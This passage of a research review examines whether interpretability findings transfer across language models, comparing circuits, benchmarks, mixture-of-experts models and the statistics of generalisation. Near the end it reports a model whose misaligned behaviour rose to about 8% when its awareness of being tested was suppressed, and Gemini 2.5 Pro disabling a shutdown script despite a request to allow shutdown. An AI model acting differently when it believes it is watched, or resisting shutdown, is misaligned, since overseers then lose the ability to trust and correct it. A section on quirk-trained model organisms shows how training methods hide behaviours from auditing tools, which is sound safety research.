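**Tokenisation** is the best controlled of these possible explanations for the contrast between Qwen and GPT. Models split names differently, so the last token of the subject may carry different information in each. Single-token prompts remove that difference. They also avoid names like "Honda Aviator", where attention could carry the answer from the first word to the last. The contrast survived in the restoration test. But with these prompts, the word after the subject became more important in all the models, so the last subject token captured less of the recall.

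The choice of prompts is harder to rule out. All of these studies drew their factual prompts wholly or mostly from CounterFact, which is convenient because it pairs each fact with a false alternative and many of its answers are single tokens. As a result, a retest on a new model usually keeps the old kind of prompt. Choe and colleagues did not separate prompts by subject area, although doing so had changed the results greatly in GPT-2 small.

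The patching method remains the weakest point. Choe and colleagues used noise for both restoration and severing, and did not repeat the tests with swapped subjects. The knockout doesn't use noise and agrees with restoration, so it is less likely that noise alone produced the contrast. But the knockout sets five layers of output to zero, which also puts the model into an unusual state, and the effect of that may differ between families.

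Researchers have compared whole recall circuits in Pythia and Qwen2.5 at several sizes, which gives more detail than asking whether attention or the MLPs matter more. The most useful next test would be to run causal tracing with swapped subjects on GPT-2 XL, Llama and Qwen, using the same facts for all three and separating subject names that contain the answer from those that don't.

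## Circuits and methods compared across several models

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares circuits for indirect object identification (IOI), induction and factual recall in Pythia and Qwen2.5, at three sizes each. Venkatesh concludes that how easily a circuit can be isolated depends more on the model's type of attention than on its size. Many researchers instead expect circuits to become harder to isolate as models grow, because a computation can be spread across more components.

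### Standard and grouped-query attention

In standard multi-head attention, which GPT-2 and Pythia use, every attention head has its own queries Q, keys K and values V:

output of head i = softmax(Qᵢ Kᵢᵀ / √d) Vᵢ

The softmax function turns the match between queries and keys into shares of attention that add up to 1, and d is the length of each query and key. In grouped-query attention, the heads in a group g share one set of keys and values:

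output of head i = softmax(Qᵢ K_gᵀ / √d) V_g

The heads in a group can still attend to different tokens, because each has its own queries, but they copy from the same values. Developers share keys and values this way to save memory, because a model that is writing text has to store them for every earlier token. Qwen2.5 1.5B has 12 heads per layer in two groups of six, so it stores a sixth as much as it would with standard attention. The 0.5B model has two groups of seven heads per layer, and the 7B model has four groups of seven.

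### How many heads a task needs

Venkatesh disabled heads and measured how much worse each model did. Performance on IOI was the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. Venkatesh ranked the heads by importance on 20 sentences, then disabled them one after another in that order on 500 sentences until the gap had shrunk by 80%. By this measure, a circuit is more concentrated if this takes fewer heads.

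The induction test used sequences of random tokens in which some token A appears twice. If B followed the first A, the model should predict B after the second. The recall test used 493 facts with one-token answers, such as the capital of France. Venkatesh ran it on the facts each model knew, and again on the facts that all three models in a family knew.

| Heads disabled to cause 80% damage | IOI | Induction | Recall, model's own facts | Recall, shared facts |
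|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Qwen2.5 needed fewer heads than Pythia on every task, and often only one. The difference was largest for recall of shared facts and small for indirect object identification (IOI). Among the Pythia models, larger ones needed slightly more heads for induction but far fewer for the facts they knew, down from 135 to 4.

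Some of the Pythia results are odd. On IOI, the logit difference between the right and wrong names was at most 0.55 for the Pythia models, which makes the right name about 1.7 times as likely as the wrong one. The original study measured a difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small. Pythia 160M did much worse than random guessing on the induction test, although Tigges and colleagues had found working induction heads in its IOI circuit. The test may be a poor fit for that model.

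### The jump in Qwen2.5's recall circuit

Recall in Qwen2.5 seems to change abruptly between the 0.5B and 1.5B models. Disabling every head in layer 0 cut accuracy by 36% in the 0.5B model, 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model. The most important head for recall was in layer 4 of the 0.5B model but in layer 0 of the larger two. The most important head for IOI moved as well, from the last layer to layer 0. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition.

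Three models are too few to support that description. Each comes from a single training run, and they differ in layer and head counts as well as size. The jump could be a real threshold, a gradual trend seen at only three points, or an accident of one run. The paper also gives inconsistent numbers of heads for breaking recall in the 0.5B model, eight in the text and one in the results table. If the table is right, the jump is in the location of the critical heads, not their number.

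### What counts as one head

The counts for Qwen2.5 and Pythia don't measure the same thing. Venkatesh explains in an appendix that disabling one shared set of keys and values in Qwen2.5 disables every head that uses it. One step in the count therefore removes six or seven heads from a Qwen model but only one from a Pythia model. In each Qwen model, the five top-scoring heads for IOI all share one set of keys and values, so they are probably the same intervention listed five times.

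This could account for much of the difference on induction. If Venkatesh disabled heads the same way in the induction test, six steps could remove up to 36 heads from Qwen2.5 1.5B and 42 from the 7B model. The Pythia models of similar size needed 22 and 28. A fairer test would block the output of one Qwen head at a time, or disable Pythia's heads in groups of six or seven.

The count also measures how easily a circuit breaks, which is different from how many parts it has, because removing one part can break a large circuit. For example, the IOI and recall circuits in Qwen2.5 may depend on one group in layer 0 and still use many components in later layers.

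In the 1.5B and 7B models, the same group is critical for both IOI and recall. These tasks have little in common, so the group may do some basic processing that most tasks need. Venkatesh's controls disabled heads in other layers and caused little or no damage, but they can't rule out a general role for layer 0. Checking how well the models predict ordinary text without that group would help.

### Attention type or model family?

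Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that a proper test would need matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. The recall test also used different prompts, giving Pythia sentences to complete and Qwen questions to answer. In GPT-2 small, Dotsinski and colleagues had found that rephrasing a prompt as a question could change the answers about as much as strengthening two heads did.

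Testing three sizes per family helps separate the effect of size from the effect of family. But the two families differ in more than attention type, so the six models amount to two data points on the effect of attention type.

Evidence from Llama 3.1 8B makes Venkatesh's explanation less likely. That model also uses grouped-query attention, but the studies of factual recall found neither a few decisive heads in it nor the reliance on early attention seen in Qwen2.5. Those studies used different tests, so they don't refute the explanation. Venkatesh also suggests that large commercial models may be easier to analyse than people assume, because most of them share keys and values in some way, but two families of open models are weak support for that.

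### A benchmark with four models

Researchers often test their new interpretability methods on only one or two models. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a two-track benchmark for comparing methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small. Its main tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a harder version.

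The circuit localisation track compares methods for finding circuits. It starts from a measure of how much of the model's behaviour a circuit reproduces:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(whole model) − m(empty circuit))

Here m is the score of the right answer minus the score of the answer to an altered prompt. The empty circuit is the model with every component's activation replaced. If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit, then f is 0.75.

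Each method must produce circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections up to all of them. Mueller and colleagues plot f against size and compute two scores from the curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. A circuit that leaves out components which lower the right answer's score can have an f above 1. This improves its CPR but worsens its CMD, because the circuit no longer behaves like the whole model.

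The causal variable localisation track compares methods for finding one concept inside a model's activations. When a model adds two numbers, for example, the concept is the carried 1. A researcher proposes a place where the model represents the carried 1, runs the model on 17 + 25, and replaces the activations at that place with their values from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the place is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. For most tasks the score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

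### The missing pairs

A circuit can only explain something the model does, so Mueller and colleagues wanted models to perform well on a task before they analysed it. The table shows how often each model answered correctly. Bold marks the combinations of model and task for which they report circuit results.

| Model | IOI | Colour questions | Addition / subtraction | ARC easy | ARC harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
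| Llama 3.1 8B | **71%** | **92%** | **96% / 88%** | **93%** | **79%** |
| Gemma 2 2B | **83%** | **100%** | 65% / 43% | **79%** | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | **99%** | **100%** | 37% / 29% | 73% | 58% |
| GPT-2 small | **92%** | 6% | 0% / 10% | 3% | 3% |

The circuit results cover 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and GPT-2 small appears in only one. IOI is the only task on which all four models can be compared, and it became popular through work on GPT-2 small. Llama's accuracy on IOI is low because the scoring lets the model produce any word. When Mueller and colleagues scored only the choice between the two names, all four models were right every time.

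Some gaps have causes other than low accuracy. Gemma and Qwen are missing from the arithmetic circuits because they split numbers into digits, so an answer often has more than one token. Qwen is also missing from ARC easy, although it got 73% right. This may be because its accuracy fell to 26% when random letters replaced A to D as the answer labels, and Mueller and colleagues wanted models to handle the altered prompts too.

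### Does the best method depend on the model?

Four of the methods they tested give a sense of how much the ranking changes. Exact patching replaces the activation on one connection at a time and measures the effect. Edge attribution patching estimates this effect from gradients, and integrated gradients make the estimate more accurate. A learned mask is a set of weights, one per connection, that researchers train to keep the model's behaviour while using few connections. These are the CMD scores on IOI:

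| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| With integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run | not run |
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

On GPT-2 small, the four methods are almost tied, with exact patching slightly ahead. On Qwen, exact patching is far behind the others. A developer who tested only on GPT-2 small would have had no reason to prefer integrated gradients, and might have chosen exact patching if compute didn't matter.

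Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done badly on Qwen because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also measures connections one at a time, so it can misjudge the effect of changing many together. Exact patching also did worse than a random circuit on a tiny model they had trained to contain a known IOI circuit. On Gemma and Llama, it would have taken more than a week, and the learned mask needed more than 80 gigabytes of memory.

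The best method can depend on the task as much as on the model. On Llama's IOI circuits, a method that scores individual neurons had a CPR of 0.42, compared with 2.08 for integrated gradients on connections. On the colour questions, the neuron method did better, with 1.87 compared with 1.05. Integrated gradients on connections had the best average over all the combinations, and it was never far behind on IOI.

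In the causal variable track, the ranking was more stable. Mueller and colleagues tested the released sparse autoencoders from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope and found that their features were generally no better than the models' neurons. On ARC easy, for instance, they located the answer in Gemma with 82% accuracy using neurons and 70% using sparse autoencoder features, and in Llama with 85% and 74%. Distributed alignment search gave the best results, but it has the advantage of training directions to match the proposed concept.

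The two models differed most clearly on the carried 1 in addition. No method located it in Gemma better than chance, while Llama showed faint signs of representing it. Mueller and colleagues think this is probably because Llama encodes a two-digit number as a single token and Gemma encodes each digit separately. So an apparent difference between mechanisms may come from how the models split up text.

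The IOI test in this track covers only GPT-2 small, because it uses the S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified in that model. Mueller and colleagues invite others to find the corresponding heads in the other three models. They also warn that GPT-2 small is much smaller and less capable than the others and so may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms, though their results don't show that it does.

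### Models trained to have a hidden behaviour

The models in the benchmark differ in many ways at once because different companies made them. Researchers can control more of these differences by training the models themselves. In AI safety, a model organism is a model deliberately trained to behave in an unusual way, often to test whether interpretability tools can find the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained the same behaviour into models by different methods and compared what the tools found.

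They chose three harmless behaviours, or quirks. One set of models treats eight false claims about baking as true, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F. Another favours Italian food, and the third brings up submarines in military discussions. They built the models from OLMo 2 1B, whose developers have published its training data, and Google's Gemma 3 1B.

Szablewski and colleagues used three basic ways to teach a quirk to a finished model. Preference training shows the model pairs of answers, with one marked as better. Training on transcripts uses example conversations that show the quirk, and training on documents uses invented articles and advertisements that imply it. They applied each either alone or mixed equally with unrelated data, which makes six methods.

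For the seventh, they repeated OLMo's original preference-training stage with the quirk added to less than 2.5% of its data. This integrated method is closer to how a real model might develop an unwanted behavior, but it requires the original training data, which the developers of most open-weight models don't release.

This produced 61 models, including some repeats with other data. Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 distilled models, which learned a quirk from another model's answers. A strong quirk is easier to detect than a weak one, so they adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates. They left the submarine models trained on documents out of their main results because an AI investigator could sometimes guess the quirk from OLMo's ordinary answers.

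They then applied four tools, mainly to the difference between a model's activations before and after it learned the quirk:

- **Steering** adds the average difference back to the activations to exaggerate whatever training changed.
- **The logit lens** converts the difference into scores for words.
- **The Jacobian lens** does the same with a correction for how representations change between layers.
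- **Activation oracles** are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

### Same quirk, different results

The submarine quirk in OLMo shows how much the training method matters. The last two columns give the total probability that the logit lens assigned to submarine-related words among its top 100.

| Training method | Answers showing the quirk | Logit lens, layer 14 | Logit lens, layer 15 |
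|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference training | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Preference pairs, mixed with other data | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Preference pairs alone | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed with other data | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Transcripts alone | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

At layer 15, the last one, the logit lens detects the quirk about 20 times more strongly in the model trained on transcripts alone than in the integrated one, although the two models bring up submarines about equally often. One layer earlier, the model trained on transcripts alone has the lowest score of the five models. The ranking of training methods therefore depends on which layer the researcher examines. Many logit-lens scores in the study are no higher than noise would produce, so the smallest figures deserve little weight.

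The integrated models had the lowest or second-lowest scores under activation oracles and steering for nearly every quirk, on both OLMo and Gemma. Distilled models were even harder to investigate. Investigators using activation oracles identified the quirk in distilled models 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in directly trained ones. Szablewski and colleagues think the usual training data for model organisms may give them an unnatural style that the tools detect. A distilled model would not inherit that style, because it learns from another model's normal-sounding answers.

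Other comparisons gave no consistent pattern. Minder and colleagues had reported that mixing in unrelated data reliably makes a quirk harder to find. But in eight comparisons on OLMo with activation oracles, mixing lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ranking of training methods sometimes stayed much the same when the base model changed, as with the Italian food quirk, and sometimes changed substantially, as with the baking quirk. Regenerating the training data for the submarine quirk made that quirk harder to find, even though the models showed it at similar rates.

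Random variation in training is a less likely explanation for these differences. Szablewski and colleagues retrained the OLMo baking models with two other data orders, and the scores changed little. But the baking quirk was already hard to detect with these tools, so the scores had less room to vary, and the researchers didn't repeat this check for the other quirks.

They tried sparse autoencoders only on the Gemma models, for which Gemma Scope 2 provides dictionaries. On prompts unrelated to the quirks, only one of 12 models scored above the noise level, and only slightly. The test covered one layer and one dictionary of 16,384 features, so it is weak evidence about dictionaries in general.

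The quirks are harmless and the models have only about a billion parameters, so the tools might do better or worse on deception in a large model. The tools also worked best when researchers had a copy of the model from before it was trained to have the quirk. An auditor of a commercial model may have nothing similar to compare it with.

### Which conclusions held

Integrated gradients on connections found good IOI circuits in all four benchmark models. This is the widest agreement in these studies, but it covers only one task. Sparse autoencoder features did no better overall than ordinary neurons in either Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1. Integrated preference training made quirks hard to find with oracles and steering on both OLMo and Gemma. Using different tests, Venkatesh and Choe et al. both found that recall in Qwen2.5 1.5B depends heavily on early attention, but this may not extend to other models.

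The advantage of exact patching on GPT-2 small did not carry over to Qwen. The ranking of training methods changed between OLMo and Gemma, and the effect of mixing in unrelated data varied even within OLMo. Venkatesh's claim that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits has not been tested outside Qwen2.5, and the results on Llama give some reason to doubt it.

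## What the cases share, and how far a finding can be generalised

Researchers adopted each default model for a practical reason, and that reason largely determined which questions they then asked. The table compares the four models used most in recent work.

| Model | What drew researchers | A main finding | What failed to carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Low cost, tutorials, known circuits | Two heads largely settle conflicts between a prompt and a stored fact | A retest on Llama 3.1 8B found no such decisive heads |
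| Pythia | Checkpoints, known data order, several seeds | Heads that do the same job form at similar times in models of different sizes | The layer where a head forms differs even between seeds |
| Gemma 2 | Dictionaries for every layer, benchmarks built around them | Simple probes usually detect a concept better than dictionary features do | No clear failure, but few retests |
| Llama 3.1 8B | A capable chatbot that fits on one graphics card, with dictionaries | Adding a difference between activations controls the answer's language better than an instruction does | The instruction won on Aya Expanse 8B |

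The findings that carried over between models mostly describe what a component does. Heads that copy a name or continue a repeated sequence turned up in both GPT-2 small and Pythia. Details carried over less well, such as the layer where a head sits, how many heads share a job, and which method finds them best. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how models work out the meaning of ambiguous words, reports that the ability developed along much the same path across seeds of Pythia 14M, but the layer with the key heads varied.

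Part of this pattern is unsurprising, because fewer results could contradict a broad claim. But someone who wants to edit, steer or monitor a model needs the details, including where to intervene and how strongly.

### The missing mixture-of-experts models

All four defaults are transformers that handle only text. They are also dense, which means that every MLP runs on every token. Many large models instead use mixture-of-experts layers, and Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, call this the dominant choice for scaling up language models. Such a layer replaces the single MLP with many smaller networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and runs only the few with the highest scores:

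output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_N E_N(x)

Here x is the activation entering the layer, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is the weight the router gives that expert, which is zero for every expert the router leaves out. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, runs 8 of its 128 experts in each layer. A model can therefore have many parameters and use only a fraction of them on any one token.

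Activation patching is harder to interpret in a mixture-of-experts model than in a dense one, because a patch can change which computations run as well as the numbers that pass through them. Suppose the router in layer 20 gives expert A a score of 2.0 and expert B a score of 1.9, and A takes the last available place. If a patch in layer 10 raises B's score by 0.05, the router still selects A. If the patch raises it by 0.15, B replaces A and the output of layer 20 changes abruptly. The measured effect then includes the consequences of switching experts as well as those of the information in the patched activation.

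Exact patching at least measures the combined effect correctly, but gradient-based estimates may not, because they rely on slopes, and the slope on either side of the switch doesn't include the jump. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how much this matters in two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. They replaced one active expert at up to three layers, on the last token of multiple-choice questions, and measured how much this changed the gap between the reference answer's score and its strongest competitor's.

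They compared these measurements with a prediction that uses gradients and second derivatives at five points between the original and replacement outputs. The average error was 0.055 on Qwen3.6 and 0.122 on Gemma 4. When they reran the interventions with later layers forced to keep their original experts, the errors fell to about 0.0002 and 0.0014, although the interventions kept over 90% of their average effect. So almost all of the error came from later layers switching experts. Using 20 points instead of five barely helped.

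Xu and colleagues then added an estimate of the switching to the prediction. This cut the error by 60% to 63% on Qwen3.6 and by 22% to 47% on Gemma 4, depending on the set of questions. But their method currently takes more computation than running the interventions directly, which is the work a gradient estimate is meant to avoid. Testing experts one at a time isn't a full substitute either, because adding up the measured effects of single replacements to predict which combinations would matter most recovered 69% of the true top five on Qwen3.6 and 77% on Gemma 4.

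These results make the most widely confirmed conclusion about circuit-finding methods less certain. Integrated gradients found good circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) in all four models of the MIB benchmark, but all four are dense. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which estimates from integrated gradients differed from the measured effects in mixture-of-experts models, and fixing the choice of experts reduced the difference. Researchers can fix the choice in every experiment, but then they can't see what the model would do if it could switch experts.

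A successful patch also doesn't show which expert was responsible. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) applied causal tracing to Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B, an older model that runs 2 of 8 experts in each layer. They restored the output of one mixture-of-experts layer at the last token and measured how far the gap between the true and false answers recovered. Then they restored one expert's contribution at a time, keeping the router's choices fixed.

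In Qwen3, restoring layer 44 widened the gap by 0.90, and a single expert in that layer accounted for 0.46 of this. The other active experts contributed almost nothing on average. In Mixtral, restoring the best layer identified beforehand widened the gap by 0.46, but the expert that had looked most promising did worse than the other active one. Only the pair stood out, beating randomly chosen pairs by 0.30. Someone who patched only whole layers would have missed this difference, because the restoration succeeded in both models.

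Lu and colleagues don't attribute the contrast to the number of experts, because the two models also differ in training, tokenizer and much else. They used CounterFact prompts and noise, as most earlier work on factual recall did, so their study tests a different type of model on the same convenient prompts. They also patched the last token of the prompt, whereas the best-known result about MLPs concerns the last token of the subject. Their study therefore doesn't show whether mixture-of-experts models store facts where GPT-2 XL seems to.

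Dense models may also have led researchers to underrate single neurons. Sparse autoencoders became popular largely because single neurons in dense models respond to several unrelated things. Herbst and colleagues tested this in 12 models by training classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of computer code, from only a few neurons, sometimes just one. Single-neuron classifiers did much better when the neuron came from an expert in a mixture-of-experts model than from a dense MLP. The advantage grew as the share of active experts fell.

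Total parameter count doesn't seem to explain the gap. OLMoE, which has about 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion of them per token, beat the dense OLMo 7B. But Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens its router sent it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. They also reported the best result from any expert in any layer, which gives a model with thousands of experts many chances to do well. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If it holds up, some of the case for training dictionaries, which takes a lot of compute, applies mainly to dense models.

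### A sample from an undefined population

A researcher who writes that "language models store facts in their MLPs" has tested a few models and is making a claim about many more. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* treats this as an inference from a sample to a population. The sample should represent the population, but interpretability researchers rarely specify the population, so readers usually can't tell whether the tested models represent it.

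Trott describes a single model by its architecture, starting parameters and training data. All three affect how a model behaves, and each can vary in countless ways. He argues that researchers need to know which of these differences matter before they can say which models a finding should apply to.

Psychology has a similar problem. English speakers from Western, industrialised countries have long been overrepresented in cognitive science studies, and Trott cites a 2010 review of the problem by Joseph Henrich and colleagues. One of the review's examples is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Its strength varies a great deal between societies, and some people barely see it. A psychologist who tested only American students could easily have mistaken their responses for a general fact about human vision.

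But psychologists know that they mean to describe human beings, and they can recruit participants in other countries. Interpretability researchers could be describing any of several populations. One is the models people use most, many of which are closed commercial systems. Another is every open-weight model released so far, including the four defaults, which all date from 2024 or earlier. A third is every model that someone could train with current methods, which nobody can sample at random. A finding could be typical of one of these populations and rare in another.

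Unlike psychologists, interpretability researchers can create the test subjects they lack, for example by retraining a small Pythia model with a different layout.

One objection is that researchers could explain each important model separately instead of generalising. Trott replies that most of them seem to want general findings. He quotes a 2020 argument by Chris Olah and colleagues. If different networks learn the same mechanisms, researchers can build a catalogue of them, like a periodic table. If they mostly don't, researchers will have to concentrate on a few models that matter to society and hope that those models stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for a middle case in which some lessons transfer and others don't. The retests so far look most like this middle case.

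### How much related models add

In the largest comparison of factual recall, Choe and colleagues tested 17 models, but eight of them descended from Qwen. Eight related models provide less evidence about language models in general than eight unrelated ones would. Survey statisticians use a formula that gives a rough idea of how much less:

effective number of models = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models from one family, and ρ is how strongly two models of the same family are correlated. It equals the share of the total variation in a measurement that comes from differences between families. Suppose that researchers measure how much recall depends on the MLPs in many models. If the variance between families is 9 and the variance within a family is 1, then ρ = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. Eight models from one family then count as

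8 / (1 + 7 × 0.9) = 8 / 7.3 ≈ 1.1

independent models. However many more models of that family someone tests, the figure can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.11. If ρ were 0.5, the eight models would count as about 1.8.

When ρ is 0.9, the 17 models count as about 4.3 independent ones. The eight Qwen descendants count as 1.1, the four Llama models (including one that DeepSeek trained further) as 1.08, the four GPT-2 models as 1.08, and GPT-J as 1.

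The formula assumes that the measurements vary equally in every model, that any two models in a family are equally similar, and that different families are independent. The last assumption is optimistic, because developers copy each other's designs and train on much of the same web text. The ρ of 0.9 is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured it for these mechanisms. The high correlations that Trott found within Pythia can't be used instead, because they compare how one score changes during training, and that score rises in every model. To estimate ρ, researchers would have to take the same measurement in several models from each of several families.

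The value of ρ also depends on what researchers measure. Certain heads form at nearly the same point in training across Pythia seeds, so a tenth seed adds little evidence about timing in other families. The layer where they form varies between seeds, so extra seeds are more useful as evidence about the layer.

### What four successes out of four can show

Even if every family were independent, a few successes would support only a modest claim. Suppose a researcher draws k families at random and finds a mechanism in all of them. If a share p of all families lacks the mechanism, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ᵏ. The largest p that would still produce it 5% of the time is

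p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

For four families this gives 1 − 0.473 = 0.527. If 53% of families lacked the mechanism, the researcher would still find it in all four about one time in 20. At the usual 95% confidence level, four successes therefore can't rule out that most families lack it.

| Families tested, all with the mechanism | Share of families that could still lack it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
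| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

The 53% is an upper limit, not an estimate. If the researcher starts by treating every possible share as equally likely, then after finding the mechanism in all four families, the probability that the next family has it is 5/6, or about 83%. A good reason to expect the mechanism would raise that probability.

The calculation assumes that the researcher draws families independently and at random from a large population, and that the test for the mechanism never makes a mistake. The four defaults meet neither condition. Researchers picked them from the families that developers had released, because they were easy to study. The 53% limit is therefore not valid for them, and the true share of families without a mechanism could be higher or lower.

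The way researchers choose models for retests can also favour success. For good reasons, they usually analyse a circuit only in models that already do the task well, which leaves out models that do it badly and perhaps differently. A retest can also miss a mechanism that is there, as may have happened when Dotsinski and colleagues failed to find decisive heads in Llama 3.1 8B. And if a mechanism changes in models that choose experts for each token, testing dense models won't reveal that, however many are tested.

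### The case for sharing a subject

Biology's model organisms are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of species, but thousands of laboratories can share the same strains and reference data. Interpretability research has benefited in similar ways. Google DeepMind trained the dictionaries for Gemma 2 once, and any group can now use them. Three teams used the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small to test common methods and scores without first working out a circuit of their own.

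The analogy is weaker in explaining why findings should transfer. Fruit flies and humans have a common ancestor, and biologists can compare their genes, which gives biologists independent reasons to expect the two species to share some mechanisms. Biologists also know roughly how closely any two species are related. Language models have no comparable family tree. Two models may share a design, some training text or even weights, but researchers don't know which of these make their mechanisms alike. Trott suggests that the field should work towards a classification, or "phylogeny", that predicts which models share which mechanisms.

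The table scores the four defaults on the six criteria that Sharkey and colleagues set for a good model organism in interpretability.

| Criterion | GPT-2 small | Pythia | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Yes | Yes | Yes, on Google's terms | Yes, on Meta's terms |
| Cheap to run | Yes | Yes, at the small sizes | Yes, at 2B | Partly |
| Resembles many other systems | Poorly | Partly | Fairly well | Fairly well |
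| Public training data | No | Yes | No | No |
| Repeatable training | No | Yes | No | No |
| Several seeds | No | Up to 410M parameters | No | No |

The scores for resemblance are the most debatable. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B do better because they are more capable and closer to current designs, but both are still dense models. Pythia meets most of the other criteria, but its parallel layout is unusual, and the sizes trained with several seeds have very little capability. The models that most resemble current systems are therefore the ones whose training nobody outside the companies that made them can repeat. OLMo 2, which has public training data and checkpoints, might better combine resemblance with repeatable training. Released dictionaries, a main attraction of both Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, satisfy none of the six criteria.

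Sharkey and colleagues also warn that a bad choice of model organism could misdirect the field. This is a serious risk because the choice is hard to reverse once tutorials, software and known results have built up around it. Researchers still use GPT-2 small, although it fails four of the six criteria.

Researchers can reduce the risk by developing an explanation in one model and then checking it in others, which takes much less computing time than it used to. *CircuitKIT* (2026) tests a toolkit for finding circuits by searching for the IOI and greater-than circuits in six model families: GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Phi-2. The searches all used integrated gradients with the same settings. Each took between 86 and 366 seconds, so running all 12 combinations of model and task three times would take less than four hours.

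Searches this fast could let researchers examine each new model instead of predicting what transfers. Trott argues that they would still need a theory to make sense of the similarities and differences they found. The *CircuitKIT* tests were also limited to six dense models of at most 2.8 billion parameters, and to two tasks that became popular through work on GPT-2 small. A search returns only a list of components, and researchers still have to work out what each one does.

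### Studying the behaviours that matter now

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind draws a different conclusion. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then looks for a proxy task, meaning a measurable task on current models that tracks progress on that problem.

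Its main example is Anthropic's usual safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction representing this awareness from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one.

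Researchers could not have studied this problem on GPT-2 small, which has no such awareness to suppress. The team says tiny models like GPT-2 small are so far from current systems that a researcher can easily end up studying quirks that won't generalise. It gives the same warning about models specially trained to misbehave. It doesn't rule out good projects on either kind, but wants them to have a more convincing goal and a better test of progress.

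The team also thinks that newer subjects produce useful results sooner because fewer people have studied them. This conflicts with the case for model organisms, where the reason to choose a subject is that people have already studied it. Which argument is stronger depends partly on a project's purpose. The team wants results that help within about ten years, and accepts that its advice about long-term goals applies less to people who mainly want to understand how networks work.

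The strongest argument for continuing to use GPT-2 small is that it is useful for testing methods. Google DeepMind's team partly agrees, since it thinks work on models unlike future systems is mostly valuable for showing which methods work. But a method's ranking can also change between models, as exact patching's did between GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5 0.5B. So a method that works on GPT-2 small still needs testing on a model closer to the ones it is meant for.

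Outsiders can follow the team's advice only so far, because only Anthropic's own researchers could edit the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders can still do some useful work without that access. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even after a request to let the shutdown happen. The model's written reasoning showed that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This work didn't require access to the model's internals, but it also didn't show which internal components produced the behaviour. To find those, outsiders will probably need the larger open-weight models, which means building tools for them first.

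### Existing, common and universal mechanisms

A more general claim needs more evidence, but papers often report what "language models" do after testing one or two of them.

The weakest claim is that a mechanism exists, for example that GPT-2 small uses name mover heads to complete IOI prompts. A researcher can establish this in one model by showing that interventions change its answers as the explanation predicts, including on prompts that weren't used to find the mechanism. The interventions should use more than one kind of replacement activation, since the IOI circuit's score of 87% turned out to depend on that choice. Testing a second model adds little, because the claim is only about the first. Existence claims can still be important. Convincing evidence that one model recalls facts without using its MLPs would refute the claim that all models rely on MLPs for recall.

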